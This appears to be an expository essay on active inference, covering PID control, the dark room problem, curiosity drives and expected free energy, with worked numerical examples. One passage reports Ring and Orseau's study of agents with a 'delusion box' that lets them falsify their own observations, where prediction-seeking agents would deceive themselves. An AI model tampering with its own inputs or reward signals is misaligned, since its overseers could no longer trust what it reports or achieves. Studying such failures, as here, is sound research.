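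Simulated agents show the same pattern. *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (2019) describes an agent that has to move a block to a target position and bring it to rest. The agent's model includes an imaginary spring that pulls the block to the target, and the agent's actions supply the force that the spring would exert if it were real. The block reaches the target even though the agent's estimates of the block's position and speed are very inaccurate.

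Defenders of active inference usually reply that the brain reduces the precision of its senses during movement, which they call sensory attenuation. Someone about to raise an arm has plenty of evidence that the arm is still down. If that evidence kept its full weight, it would correct the prediction before the reflexes could fulfil it. Friston and colleagues argue more generally that action depends on the relative precision of predictions and senses, and that sensory input can overwhelm a weak prediction.

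In the temperature example, though, attenuation weakens the action, because the precision of the sensor also multiplies the error in the action rule. The agent with the imaginary spring uses a rule of the same form. Reducing the sensor's precision from 1 to 0.25 has these effects:

| Sensor precision | Prior precision | Belief | Push to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 36.5°C | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 36.85°C | 0.46 |
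| 1 | 0.25 | 35.4°C | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 36°C | 0.25 |

With a sensor precision of zero, the belief would be exactly 37°C and the system would not act at all.

Attenuation strengthens the push only if the system uses two sensory weights, a low one for updating the belief and a high one for driving the reflex. With the strong prior and weights of 0.25 and 1, the push rises to 1.85. A body could work this way because a reflex can run through the spinal cord while the brain discounts the same signal. But the two weights no longer come from a single sensory term in the free energy. Attenuation can explain how a false prediction lasts long enough to cause a movement, but it also moves the belief further from the truth, to 36.85°C.

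A better solution is to make the prediction about the future. A person can know that their arm is down now and believe that it will be up in a second, and both may be true. This approach requires a model of how the agent's own actions lead from one state to the other. The simple action rule lacks such a model, but planning provides one.

### From prediction error to PID control

When a system holds its belief firmly at the target, the action rule becomes proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a standard engineering method. PID control adds a derivative output to the two described for the thermostat. This third output responds to how fast the error is changing and damps the swings that feedback can cause. According to *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019), more than 90% of industrial controllers use PID control or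 the version without the derivative output.

The rule in *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* includes prediction errors for the reading, for its speed of change and for its acceleration, with precisions u₀, u₁ and u₂. Suppose that the system always predicts a constant reading r. It then predicts a speed and acceleration of zero, and if more action raises the reading, the rule is

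da/dt = u₀(r − x) − u₁ dx/dt − u₂ d²x/dt²

Write e for the error r − x. Adding up both sides over time gives, apart from a constant,

a = u₀ ∫e dt + u₁e + u₂ de/dt

These are the integral, proportional and derivative outputs, and the three precisions are their strengths. Baltieri and Buckley argue that a simple linear model that only approximates the environment's behavior is enough to produce such a controller. They also use the correspondence to tune the controller. Engineers have to balance quick correction against sensitivity to noise and to mistakes about the system. The active inference version makes these choices by estimating how uncertain each kind of prediction is.

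The match with PID control depends on the belief staying at r whatever the sensor reads. *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (2021) obtains the version without the derivative output only in the limit where a time constant of the model shrinks to zero. In this limit, the "belief" carries no information about the present temperature and is only a reference value. "Goal" would be a more natural name for it, and the system could keep a separate, accurate estimate of its temperature. The derivation therefore shows that active inference includes ordinary feedback control, but doesn't show that a thermostat acts because it has a false belief.

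### A car that learns to expect the hilltop

Friston and colleagues used a standard test problem to argue that an agent can learn to act without reward. A car sits in a valley between two hills and has to park near the top of one of them. Its engine is too weak to climb the slope directly, so the car must first back up the other hill and use the momentum from the descent. In reinforcement learning, an agent usually learns this from a reward for reaching the target.

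Friston and colleagues began with a desired distribution, concentrated on the target position and a speed of zero. They then designed an artificial valley in which extra forces, depending on the car's position and speed, carried it to the target from wherever it started. They chose these forces by minimising the divergence between the desired distribution and the one the car would eventually settle into.

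Next, they placed the agent in this artificial valley with its actions switched off. In each of 16 trials, a random push moved the car away and the extra forces brought it back. The agent learned how the car moved and came to expect it to end up on the hill. Finally, they removed the extra forces, switched the actions on and stopped the learning. The car no longer moved as the agent expected, so the agent acted to remove the difference. It backed up the left hill, drove up the right one and kept applying a small force to stay there.

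The agent still succeeded when Friston and colleagues added a force like a strong wind. Because it didn't expect any wind, its actions cancelled the force, and the agent never perceived it. They also repeated the simulation with less and less precise prior expectations. As precision fell, the car first rocked back and forth until it had more than enough momentum, then kept moving around the bottom of the valley without leaving, and finally stopped trying to climb. They suggested that dopamine might encode this precision in the brain, which could help explain why people with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, have difficulty moving. The simulation shows that the model can produce such a pattern, but it isn't evidence about dopamine itself.

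The agent received no reward, and it had no value function, the estimate of future reward that many reinforcement learning methods use. But its designers had already found forces that led to the target, and the agent learned to reproduce the resulting motion. They also gave the agent the correct form of the equations of motion, so it had to learn only the values in them. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the desired distribution encodes an implicit cost function. So the simulation supports the claim that the agent doesn't need a reward, but the people who trained it still used an objective.

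*Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* presents a later version of the problem. The agent in this version also needs no value function, and it finds the target almost immediately, but only after someone gives it a cost function.

### Replacing costs with expectations

Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, make the more general claim that prior expectations can replace cost functions. Their first construction starts with an ordinary decision problem and its best policy π. They give the agent the prior expectation that each state will lead to the state that would follow if the agent obeyed π. The agent then chooses the action whose sensory result is most probable under this expectation, which is the action π prescribes.

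The proof works for any optimal policy, but someone has to know the policy before writing the expectation, and the usual way to find it is to minimise a cost function. The construction reproduces the policy without explaining why the agent should follow it, as does the utility function that gives 1 to whatever a policy does. Friston and colleagues say that they want to include optimal control within a broader theory, not offer another way to implement it.

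In their second, more informative construction, the agent has a prior expectation only about where it will be at the end, and it infers its own future actions as hidden states. For the mountain car, they divide position and speed into 1,024 combined states, allow five levels of push, and specify that the car will end at the target with zero speed. They don't specify the route, which the agent has to infer within a single trial, including the initial climb in the wrong direction. However, the agent now needs a model of what its actions do.

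Friston and colleagues also argue that expectations can specify some behaviour that no value function over states can specify. An agent that always moves towards states of higher value cannot keep going round a loop, because it would eventually return to a state of lower value. Walking and writing involve such loops, and an agent can produce them by expecting to make them. In a simulation from the 2009 paper, the agent expected to follow a complicated looping path called a Lorenz attractor, and its actions kept it on that path even though its surroundings would otherwise have brought it to rest.

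This is an advantage over a value function that depends only on the present state, but not over a utility function defined on whole histories, which can also favour going round a loop.

### Are a system's usual states its goals?

A living thing, unlike a simulated car, can't get its expectations from a designer. Friston and colleagues start from the observation that organisms survive only if they stay within a small range of states. A fish, for example, has to stay in water. They use entropy to measure how widely an organism's sensations vary. If the share of time that one organism spends in each state matches the distribution over many such organisms, this entropy equals the organism's long-run average surprise. An organism that keeps to its usual states therefore has low average surprise. They conclude that rewards are just sensory states that the organism visits often.

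Other writers explain the idea through the organism's model. *A tale of two densities* describes the generative model as a control system that keeps an organism within the bounds typical of its kind. Kenny describes predictions as driven by the requirement that future sensations come from a steady, long-run distribution. A common objection is that such a system should retreat to a dark room, where little can surprise it. A separate problem is that an organism may not want the states that are usual for it.

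A prisoner in a cold cell may have cold hands nine days out of ten. Given those frequencies, warm hands are far more surprising than cold ones, but the prisoner would still put on gloves. The mountain car raises the same difficulty. Left alone, it comes to rest at the bottom of the valley. It occupies as narrow a range of states there as it would parked on the hill, so low entropy gives no reason to prefer the hill. Friston and colleagues had to specify the desired distribution separately and then design a valley in which the desired state was also the usual one. An agent that learned by the same process in the ordinary valley would have learned to expect the bottom.

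They accept part of this objection. An organism exists because it keeps to a small number of states, and it keeps to them because it exists, so they say that calling those states optimal would be tautological. The same is true of anything that lasts, including a marble at the bottom of a bowl.

A defender could reply that the relevant states are usual for the kind of organism, even if not for a particular member. Human bodies have stayed near 37°C for a very long time, and a year in a cold cell does not change an inherited expectation. This explains the gloves, but it relies on natural selection instead of frequency. Powers needed the same explanation for his highest reference values. Being usual for the kind is also not enough to make a state a goal, since failing eyesight is usual among old people, and they buy glasses.

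## Why would a system that minimises surprise not hide in a dark room?

A system whose only aim is to avoid surprise should apparently find somewhere dark and quiet and stay there. Philosophers call this the dark room problem. The blog post *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy* quotes a 2009 passage in which Friston and his coauthors wrote that friends and colleagues "invariably" raised this objection. Most answers add something to the aim of predicting well, and it is hard to tell whether the addition is a goal.

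### The objection in numbers

Suppose an agent can live in either of two rooms. The dark room always produces the same observation, while the lit room shows one of four pictures, chosen at random each time. The agent has learned these frequencies. The dark room's observation has a probability of 1 and a surprise of 0 bits, and each picture has a probability of 1/4 and a surprise of 2 bits. If the agent minimises its average surprise, it therefore chooses the dark room. Further learning cannot change this, because no predictor can average less than 2 bits of surprise in the lit room.

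The usual answer gives the agent one fixed expectation that covers both rooms. If darkness has a probability of 1/16 and each picture 15/64, darkness has a surprise of 4 bits and each picture 2.09, so the agent chooses the lit room. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, distinguish the entropy of the sensations from their average surprise under the agent's model. The difference is the KL divergence between what the room provides and what the model predicts, which is 0.09 bits in the lit room and 4 in the dark one. A dark room can suit another species, and *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* gives the example of a bat.

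This answer works only if the probability of darkness is at most 1/5. Above that, darkness is more probable than any single picture, and the agent goes back to the dark.

The expectation also has to be fixed, because the agent will eventually retreat to the dark room if learning can change it. Suppose the agent estimates probabilities by counting and starts as if it had already made 16 observations, one of them dark. After three more dark observations, darkness has a probability of 4/19, or 0.21, and each picture slightly less than 0.20, so the agent now prefers to stay. A stronger expectation only delays this change. If the agent had started with 1,600 imaginary observations in the same proportions, the change would have taken 276 dark observations.

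Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, do fix these expectations. They describe them as the agent's goals, unaffected by sensory input, and treat the logarithm of each probability as a utility. Their agent minimises only the KL divergence between likely and desired outcomes, which amounts to maximising expected utility plus the entropy of the outcomes. In the two rooms, it would choose darkness only if it expected darkness with a probability above 1/2. They call the entropy term exploration. But the lit room has an entropy of 2 bits even for an agent that has seen the four pictures a thousand times, so the term makes the agent favour variety even when it has nothing left to learn.

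### Is the fixed expectation a goal from outside?

Friston, Thornton and Clark wrote their paper as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher, and they didn't fully agree. Thornton, the information theorist, presents a dilemma. If an agent can have any expectations, we can describe any behaviour as reducing surprise, so the claim that agents minimise surprise is true by definition. If an agent's expectations only reflect how often it has each sensation, the claim has content, but it predicts that animals will sit in the dark.

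He illustrates the first half with robots designed to film football matches. A pink blob appears in the camera image. One robot expects images to consist of blobs, so it does nothing. Another expects texture and wanders around the stadium until it finds a tartan flag. A third infers that a pink elephant is on the pitch and flees. All three minimise surprise, and their behaviour differs only because they assign probabilities differently.

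Friston replies that evolution determines which expectations an agent has. Some animals evolved to live in caves, and they find darkness unsurprising. He argues that for any given environment, one model has the lowest average free energy, and that selection favours it. Clark objects that a wood contains many species, each adapted in its own way, and that nothing in the theory determines which is optimal.

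The two rooms raise a further problem for Friston's reply. An agent that expects darkness and stays in the dark has an average surprise of 0 bits, while no agent in the lit room can average less than 2 bits. If selection favoured low surprise alone, it would favour the agent in the dark. That agent is at a disadvantage only if something else about the dark room harms it, such as a lack of food. Friston could count starvation as surprising, but only an agent that expects to eat would find it so. Survival and reproduction, rather than low surprise, then explain that expectation, as they do the inherited expectation of 37°C.

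An artificial agent's preferences come from its designers. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, report that researchers who test active inference on standard reinforcement learning tasks commonly use the task's reward signal as the observation the agent should prefer. They also found that the choice of preferences affects what an agent learns. In a simple grid world, agents with intermediate goals as well as a final one performed best, but learned less about how their actions changed the world.

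### The dispute over optimistic predictions

*The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) argues that the objection holds even though anyone in a dark room eventually gets hungry, because hunger is easy to predict. A person lying in the dark can expect to grow hungrier and then die, and each stage will confirm the prediction. The theory still has to explain why minimising prediction error would make the person get up.

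A person who predicts that they will eat could still remove the prediction error by dropping the prediction, which is often easier than finding food. A theory could hold that some predictions, such as "I drink when I'm thirsty", cannot change. But people refuse water during a religious fast or when they learn it is unsafe. Adding an exception for every such case turns the prediction into a description of whatever people do.

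Sun and Firestone compare this with a 1950s dispute about behaviourism, the view that rewards and punishments explain behaviour. B. F. Skinner said that people who talk to themselves are reinforcing their own behaviour. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that self-reinforcement could explain anything. In the same way, one could explain dancing by saying that people predict they won't stay still.

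Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that some predictions are optimistic and have high precision. The body keeps predicting adequate blood sugar during a famine, and the resulting error drives the search for food. In a hunger striker, social or ideological expectations temporarily have higher precision than bodily predictions. Precision also explains how a goal can turn back into a belief, as when a child who saw herself as brilliant at mathematics finds that she isn't and revises the prediction. They argue that the theory is testable because, once researchers specify an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything else must follow from minimising long-term error. That may be so, but the initial expectations then play the role that goals play in other theories.

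In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone add a drip and a thermostat to the dark room so that it satisfies every bodily expectation. People would still want to leave. One could explain this by saying that people make further optimistic predictions, such as seeing friends or walking in the mountains, but which predictions count as optimistic depends on what a person wants. An ascetic, for example, might optimistically predict a day alone.

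Pessimistic predictions are a harder case for the view that predictions cause the actions that fulfil them. Someone going out for the evening may predict that they will drink too much, and ask friends to stop them. On this view, the prediction should make them drink more. A system with two distributions avoids this problem because it can predict heavy drinking in one distribution, q, and represent sobriety as the goal in another, g. But this gives up the claim that a single kind of state can serve as both belief and desire.

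In *Curious Inferences* (2020), Seth, Millidge and colleagues defend the theory differently, arguing that an agent that minimises error over a long period has to learn about its surroundings, so it accepts some surprise now to avoid more later. They propose scoring plans by expected free energy, which includes a term for information gained. Sun and Firestone respond that the period is unspecified and could be a day, a lifetime or the history of a species. They also point out that people replay favourite songs, which teach them little, and that a terminally ill patient may finally take an exciting trip. Seth and colleagues accept that their approach may not explain poetry or rollercoasters in detail. They present the free energy principle as a framework for generating testable models, not as a testable hypothesis.

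Klein (2020), in the unpublished letter *Predictive Processing*, adds a practical objection. Survival often depends on speed, and correcting a model by its errors can be slow. Suppose you open your front door and see an elephant. If the error signal shows only that the prediction was wrong, the brain needs many guesses to identify the animal. If the signal is detailed enough to identify the elephant at once, the brain could have sent the image itself and skipped the prediction.

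Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, use a simulated agent to argue that the paradox arises mainly from the belief that agents should have accurate models of the world. An agent that doesn't aim at accuracy has no reason to seek out a dark room, where accurate prediction is easiest. But its prediction is then only a reference value, as in PID control, and the question of what sets that value remains.

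### Drives built from prediction alone

Researchers have also looked for drives that use no preferred observations and still lead out of the dark room. Such drives have to counter an agent's tendency to settle where its observations are easiest to predict, which appeared in a recent simulation. Pae (2026), in *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents*, trained an agent without external reward in a grid with three zones that differed only in how noisy their observations were. The agent learned to predict its next observation, and training penalised its policy for prediction errors. Pae also added an entropy term, which favours random actions, to keep the policy from choosing only a few actions. In the first 20 of 200 episodes, the agent wandered through all three zones. By the last 20, it spent nearly all its time in the quietest.

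Pae intended this result, because the study examined how the agent's internal state responded to changes in noise levels, and that required an agent with a stable preference. The result still shows that random actions do not solve the dark-room problem, because they keep the agent moving without giving it any interest in what it might find.

Reversing the sign of the cost makes the agent seek prediction error. It then leaves the dark room, but it can get stuck in front of anything random. In the two-room example, the lit room keeps supplying 2 bits of surprise for ever, although the agent has nothing more to learn there. Getting stuck in this way is often called the noisy television problem. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent change the channel, which greatly slowed its progress through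 the maze.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed in 1991 that an agent should seek learning progress, the rate at which its predictions improve. Neither darkness nor random pictures offer any. In a room that shows the four pictures in a fixed order, each picture has a surprise of 2 bits at first and none once the agent has learned the order. The agent stays while its predictions are improving and then loses interest. Van de Cruys and colleagues similarly suggest that people prefer rich surroundings partly because they expect to get better at predicting them.

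Predictive information measures how much past observations help predict future ones. It equals the entropy of the next observation minus the entropy that remains once the past is known. For random pictures this is 2 − 2 = 0, and for pictures in a fixed order it is 2 − 0 = 2. An agent driven to maximise predictive information would favour surroundings that are both varied and predictable, even after learning them. It would therefore keep watching the same sequence indefinitely, though it would prefer a longer one.

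Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. Formally, it is the maximum mutual information between actions and later observations, across all ways of choosing the actions. Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. A fourth room has four buttons that each display a different picture, so the agent's empowerment there is 2 bits. In the other rooms, it is zero because the agent's actions inside them don't change what it observes.

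The table gives the values in bits per observation. The agent begins without knowing the order of the pictures or what the buttons do.

| Room | Surprise after learning | Total fall in surprise | Predictive information | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random pictures | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pictures in a fixed order | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Pictures chosen by button | 0 | 2 | 0 to 2, depending on what the agent presses | 2 |

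### Agents that can falsify their inputs

An agent that can tamper with its own senses can make a dark room instead of finding one. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied this possibility for idealised agents with unlimited computing power. Each agent has a "delusion box" that can replace its observations with the output of any program the agent chooses.

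Ring and Orseau describe a prediction-seeking agent that gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation and 0 otherwise. The agent has access to a "delusion box", which lets it replace its observations with the output of a program it chooses. They argue that it will use the box because the real world may be hard to predict, while a program that always outputs the same thing is easy to predict. The agent would then predict perfectly but learn nothing about the world.

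Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. It may try the box to find out how it works, but they argue that the agent will not keep using it, because the agent chose the program and so the output is no surprise and rules out nothing. They compared four kinds of agent, including one that seeks reward and one that seeks a specified goal, and only the knowledge-seeking agent had no lasting reason to deceive itself.

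The argument assumes an environment without chance. In a random environment, an agent that seeks improbable observations would keep watching a noisy television, because each random image is improbable. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) avoided this by measuring how much each observation changes the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in. Once the agent knows that the screen is random, more random images don't change those beliefs.

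Empowerment offers less protection if the agent measures it at its own sensors. An agent that can choose any program for the box can choose any observation, so it could have high empowerment while controlling only what it sees.

### What such drives can supply as goals

These drives meet one requirement for a goal because an agent can fail at them, as an agent that seeks learning progress does in the dark room. However, they are not clearly alternatives to reward. Each gives the agent a number to maximise, and Pae's training rule uses prediction error just as it would use a reward with its sign reversed. But the agent calculates the number from its own predictions, so nobody has to supply a list of good and bad outcomes.

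Surprise after learning, learning progress, predictive information and empowerment depend only on probabilities, so none of them can single out a particular outcome. If we swapped two pictures everywhere in the example, every value in the table would stay the same. Likewise, none of these drives can make an agent prefer a body temperature of 37°C to one of 30°C because of the temperature itself.

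Seeking empowerment can indirectly lead an agent to prefer one temperature to another if temperature affects how well it can act. A body at 30°C moves badly and a frozen one cannot move at all, so the agent has a reason to keep warm. It has the same reason to eat and to avoid being locked up. But it has no reason to prefer either of two temperatures if it can act equally well at both. In the room with four buttons, its empowerment is 2 bits whichever button it presses.

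## How does an agent plan when its goal is a probability distribution?

Drives built from prediction alone cannot single out a particular outcome, so active inference adds a goal distribution, g, which gives the highest probabilities to the observations the agent should bring about, such as body temperatures close to 37°C. Papers on active inference usually call g the agent's prior preferences. The agent's forecast is a separate distribution, q, which gives the probability of each observation under a particular plan. An agent in icy water can therefore predict a body temperature of 35°C while its goal stays at 37°C, so it can act without believing anything false.

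A plan here is a fixed sequence of actions. The active inference literature calls this a policy, although the actions do not depend on what the agent observes along the way.

### Expected free energy

The agent scores each plan by its expected free energy, G, and prefers plans with low scores. For a single future step,

G = Σ q(x) [−log g(x)] − I(z; x)

The sum is the average surprise of the plan's observations, with surprise calculated from the goal distribution instead of the forecast. I(z; x) is the mutual information between the hidden state and the observation, or how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state. For a plan with several steps, the agent adds up each step's score. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) also subtracts what the agent expects to learn about its model's parameters, such as the effects of its actions.

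Suppose food is behind one of two doors, with equal probability, and the agent cannot open either door yet. It can play a lottery machine that gives food half the time, regardless of which door hides the other food. Or it can look at a card that reads "left" or "right" and is always correct. Its goal distribution assigns a probability of 0.5 to getting food, 0.1 to getting nothing, and 0.2 to each of the card's two messages.

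Under g, food has a surprise of 1 bit and nothing has 3.32, so the lottery averages 2.16 bits. Either of the card's messages has a surprise of 2.32 bits. If the agent minimized only expected surprise, it would play the lottery. But the card also reveals which door hides the food, and subtracting this 1 bit of information lowers its score to 1.32. The lottery gives no information about the doors, so its score stays at 2.16, and the agent chooses the card because it has the lower score. In this scoring, one bit of information offsets a halving of the goal probability.

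We can rearrange the formula by writing the mutual information as the entropy of the observation minus the entropy that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state. This gives

G = KL(q‖g) + Σ q(z) H(x|z)

The KL divergence, which the literature calls risk, measures how far the forecast is from the goal. The remaining term, ambiguity, is the average uncertainty about the observation for someone who already knows the hidden state. In bits, the two options come out as follows:

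| Option | Expected surprise under g | Information gained | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 2.16 | 0 | 1.16 | 1 | 2.16 |
| Card | 2.32 | 1 | 1.32 | 0 | 1.32 |

The lottery has the lower risk, and the agent rejects it only because it is ambiguous. Even someone who knew where the food was could not predict what the machine would do. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares avoiding ambiguity to looking for lost keys under a streetlight, where a person can at least see whether the keys are there.

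### From scores to actions

The agent gives each plan a probability proportional to 2^(−G), where G is the plan's score in bits. In the example, it looks at the card with probability 0.64 and plays the lottery with probability 0.36. Without the information term, the probabilities would be 0.47 and 0.53.

Some agents keep no record of their own actions and must infer which plan they have been following. Torresan and colleagues therefore add each plan's variational free energy to its score. This free energy is high when the plan fits past observations poorly.

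The agent still has to choose its next action. One rule is to follow the most probable plan. Another is to add up the probabilities of all the plans that begin with the same action and take the action with the highest total. Suppose one plan begins with a step left and has probability 0.4, while two others begin with a step right and have probability 0.3 each. The agent goes left under the first rule and right under the second, because the plans that begin with a step right total 0.6. Researchers who use the theory to model human choices can instead pick the action at random, using each action's total as its probability.

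### How much the goal distribution decides

Small changes to g can reverse the agent's choice. If the designer raises the goal probability of getting nothing from 0.1 to 0.2 and lowers that of each message from 0.2 to 0.15, the lottery scores 1.66 and the card 1.74, so the agent plays the lottery. The goal probability of food and the world itself stay the same.

How the designer divides up the outcomes also matters. Suppose the card is blank, so that looking at it produces one observation instead of two, and the designer gives this observation the whole 0.4. Its surprise is then 1.32 bits and it carries no information, so the blank card scores the same as the informative one. Splitting the 0.4 between two messages raises the informative card's surprise by one bit, but the information term offsets this. The agent prefers the informative card only if the designer gives its two messages more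 total probability than the blank card's single observation.

The grid-world experiment by Torresan and colleagues shows the effect of g in more detail. Each agent started in the top left corner of a 3 by 3 grid and had to reach the bottom right corner. It could see which tile it was on, but it had to learn what its four actions did, and it had no record of which ones it had taken. Each episode allowed four moves, so there were 256 possible plans. Only the six plans with two moves down and two to the right, in any order, succeed.

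The agents differed only in their goal distributions. A "hard" goal put nearly all the probability on one tile, while a "soft" goal spread it out, with more on the tiles closer to the target. Some agents had a single g for the whole episode, based on the final tile. Others had a different g for each step, which marked out a route. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each of the four resulting kinds for 200 episodes.

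With hard goals and a marked route, all ten agents reached the target in every episode from the eighth onwards. With soft goals and a marked route, they learned more slowly, and some still failed in several episodes after the seventeenth. Agents without a route improved at first, but their success rate fell sharply around episode 50. It soon recovered, and at least 60% of them then succeeded in most episodes.

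Among the agents without a route, those with soft goals did slightly better: they were on the target tile 15% of the time, compared with 14.2% for those with hard goals. These figures appear to be shares of all time steps. If so, the maximum is 20%, because an agent can reach the target only on the last of its five steps.

Agents without a marked route sometimes gave failing plans better scores than successful ones, because they did not know where the failing plans led. For example, suppose that g gives the target tile 0.92 and each of the other eight tiles 0.01, and consider only the risk, which dominated the scores in the experiment. If an agent knows a successful route, it knows that the first three moves end on tiles with a probability of 0.01 under g. Each of these moves adds 6.64 bits and the last move adds 0.12, for a total of 20.05. If the agent has no idea where an untried plan leads,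 it spreads its forecast evenly over the nine tiles, so each step adds only 2.75 bits, for a total of 11. With a marked route and hard goals, the successful plan matches g at every step and totals 0.48 bits.

The agents without a route still succeeded most of the time, because they added up probabilities across plans instead of following the best-scoring one. The six successful plans together gave enough probability to moving right or down. The preference for untried plans also helps, because an agent that follows one learns where it leads.

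Agents with a marked route and hard goals settled on one path, while those without a route eventually found all six and learned more about what their actions did. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the agents without a route might cope better if an obstacle blocked one path, but did not test this.

A designer who marks a route has already solved the task for the agent. Torresan and colleagues conclude that goal-directed behaviour does not come from minimising free energy alone, and that specifying g serves the same purpose as designing a reward function. They compare soft goals to frequent rewards and hard goals to rare ones. Whether g is mathematically equivalent to a utility function is a separate question.

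### Does the formula follow from free energy?

Supporters of active inference often present expected free energy as a consequence of the basic theory. An agent minimises free energy, so it must expect to choose plans that will keep free energy low, and expected free energy is supposed to measure how well a plan does this. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) argues that expected free energy is not the free energy of the future. When the ordinary free energy formula is averaged over the observations that the agent predicts, information gain has a plus sign, so an agent that minimises this average should learn as little as possible.

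Ordinary perception carries the same penalty. Moving a belief away from its prior adds to free energy, so the move is worthwhile only if the new belief explains the observation better. Millidge and colleagues show that subtracting the information gain from their quantity produces expected free energy. They conclude that the exploratory term is in the formula "by construction" and does not follow from the theory.

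In the card example, the goal is a distribution over observations. If the agent's inferences are exact, the rest of the formula offsets the penalty, and the total equals the expected surprise. The total is 2.16 for the lottery and 2.32 for the card, so the agent plays the lottery, which has the lower total.

The example also illustrates their point that variational free energy is an upper bound on surprise, but expected free energy is not an upper bound on expected surprise, because it is lower by the amount of information gained. When the agent chooses the card over the lottery, its expected free energy falls from 2.16 to 1.32, but its expected surprise rises from 2.16 to 2.32.

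Millidge and colleagues propose replacing expected free energy with the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it desires. They say an agent using this divergence explores in the same way, because it contains the same information term. But it also contains a term that rewards observations that are hard to predict even from the hidden state, which changes the result. They construct the desired future by combining g with the agent's inferences about hidden states. When those inferences are exact, everything in the divergence cancels except the risk, KL(q‖g). The lottery then scores 1.16 and the card 1.32, so the agent goes back to the lottery. The replacement has a clearer justification, but with exact inference it reduces to the divergence that Schwartenbeck and colleagues used, which favours variety whether or not the agent learns from it.

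Kenny replaces expected free energy with a single KL divergence between the agent's beliefs and its model, which covers both perception and planning. The agent treats future states and observations as additional unknowns. For the past, the divergence is the variational free energy, and for the future, it measures how far the agent's predicted states are from those its model leads it to expect. Standard algorithms are guaranteed to lower this divergence at every update, but there is no such guarantee for expected free energy.

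Kenny also argues that the usual derivation of expected free energy relies on two approximations that undermine it. One is that an observation does not change the probabilities of the hidden states. The other is that the model's joint distribution equals g multiplied by the agent's inference from observations to states. Together they make states and observations independent, so the mutual information, the term that should make the agent explore, is zero. Without the approximations, the expected value of free energy is the risk over hidden states plus the entropy of the observations. An agent that minimised this sum would avoid observations it could not predict, including the message on a card.

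### Goals over states or over observations

Kenny's formula compares hidden states with a goal, while the card example compares observations. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues show that this choice affects both the score and its justification. They prove that when the goal is a distribution over observations, expected surprise minus information gain equals risk plus ambiguity. If the designer instead sets a goal over states and derives the goal over observations from it, risk plus ambiguity is at least as large when calculated over states as when calculated over observations. The two are equal if each state produces its own distinct observation.

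When a sensor is unreliable, a designer cannot always translate a goal over sensor readings into a matching goal over states. Suppose a sensor reads "warm" with probability 0.6 when a body is warm and 0.4 when it is cold. A goal of 80% warm readings is impossible to reach, because even a body that is always warm produces only 60%. Solving for the matching goal over states gives "probabilities" of 2 for warm and −1 for cold. Champion and colleagues stress that an agent can still plan with either kind of goal.

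They also find that the version with risk over states plus ambiguity is better justified, because it can be derived from the assumption that the agent will reach its preferred states. For the version with observations, which the literature usually explains in terms of information gain, they find only the argument that its terms make intuitive sense.

The choice also matters in practice, because a lamp beside the sensor, as in the thermostat example, can satisfy a goal for the sensor's readings but not one for the room's temperature, as long as the agent's model includes the lamp's effect.

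### A defence from physics

Da Costa and colleagues defend expected free energy on different grounds. They model an agent and its surroundings as changing together at random, and ask how probable each course of action is, given the agent's past. They assume that the agent is "precise", meaning that a sufficiently detailed description of the outside world determines everything it senses and does. They argue that this holds for people because classical mechanics governs large bodies. Under this assumption, the expected free energy of a course of action equals the negative logarithm of its probability. On this account, any agent that meets the assumptions behaves as active inference describes, whether or not it calculates anything.

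However, if the state of the world determines the observation, ambiguity is always zero. In the card example, a detailed enough description of the world includes the inside of the lottery machine. The machine's result then reveals one bit about the hidden state, which lowers the lottery's score to 1.16, and the agent prefers the lottery to the card. So the agent chooses the card only if its model treats the lottery as noise. Champion and colleagues quote Friston and his coauthors as accepting that ambiguity is redundant in such systems. They keep the term in applications so that agents seek out unambiguous situations.

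Da Costa and colleagues also use the word "preferences" in an unusual way, to mean the probability of each future given the agent's past, before anyone specifies what the agent will do. An observer would use the same distribution to predict what will happen. Under this definition, the prisoner in the cold cell counts as preferring cold hands. The derivation may describe an agent's behaviour correctly, but a designer who writes down g in advance needs a separate reason to use the formula.

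Da Costa and colleagues also argue that the formula makes agents behave sensibly, and they illustrate this with a maze. An agent starts in the middle and has two moves. One of the two upper arms pays $1,000 for each step spent there and the other costs $1,000, but the agent doesn't know which is which. A cue in the lower arm shows which one pays. According to Da Costa and colleagues, an active inference agent visits the cue and then collects $1,000, as most people do. They say that an agent that maximises expected reward has no reason to prefer any first move, since each has an expected reward of zero, so it will waste its first move a quarter of the time by staying in the middle.

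That is true only of an agent that looks one move ahead. An agent that plans both moves knows it will be able to use what it learns. Staying in the middle is worth $0 on average. Visiting the cue is worth $1,000, and so is trying an upper arm, which yields either $2,000 or $0 in total. A reward maximiser would therefore never stay in the middle, but it would be indifferent between the cue and the gamble.

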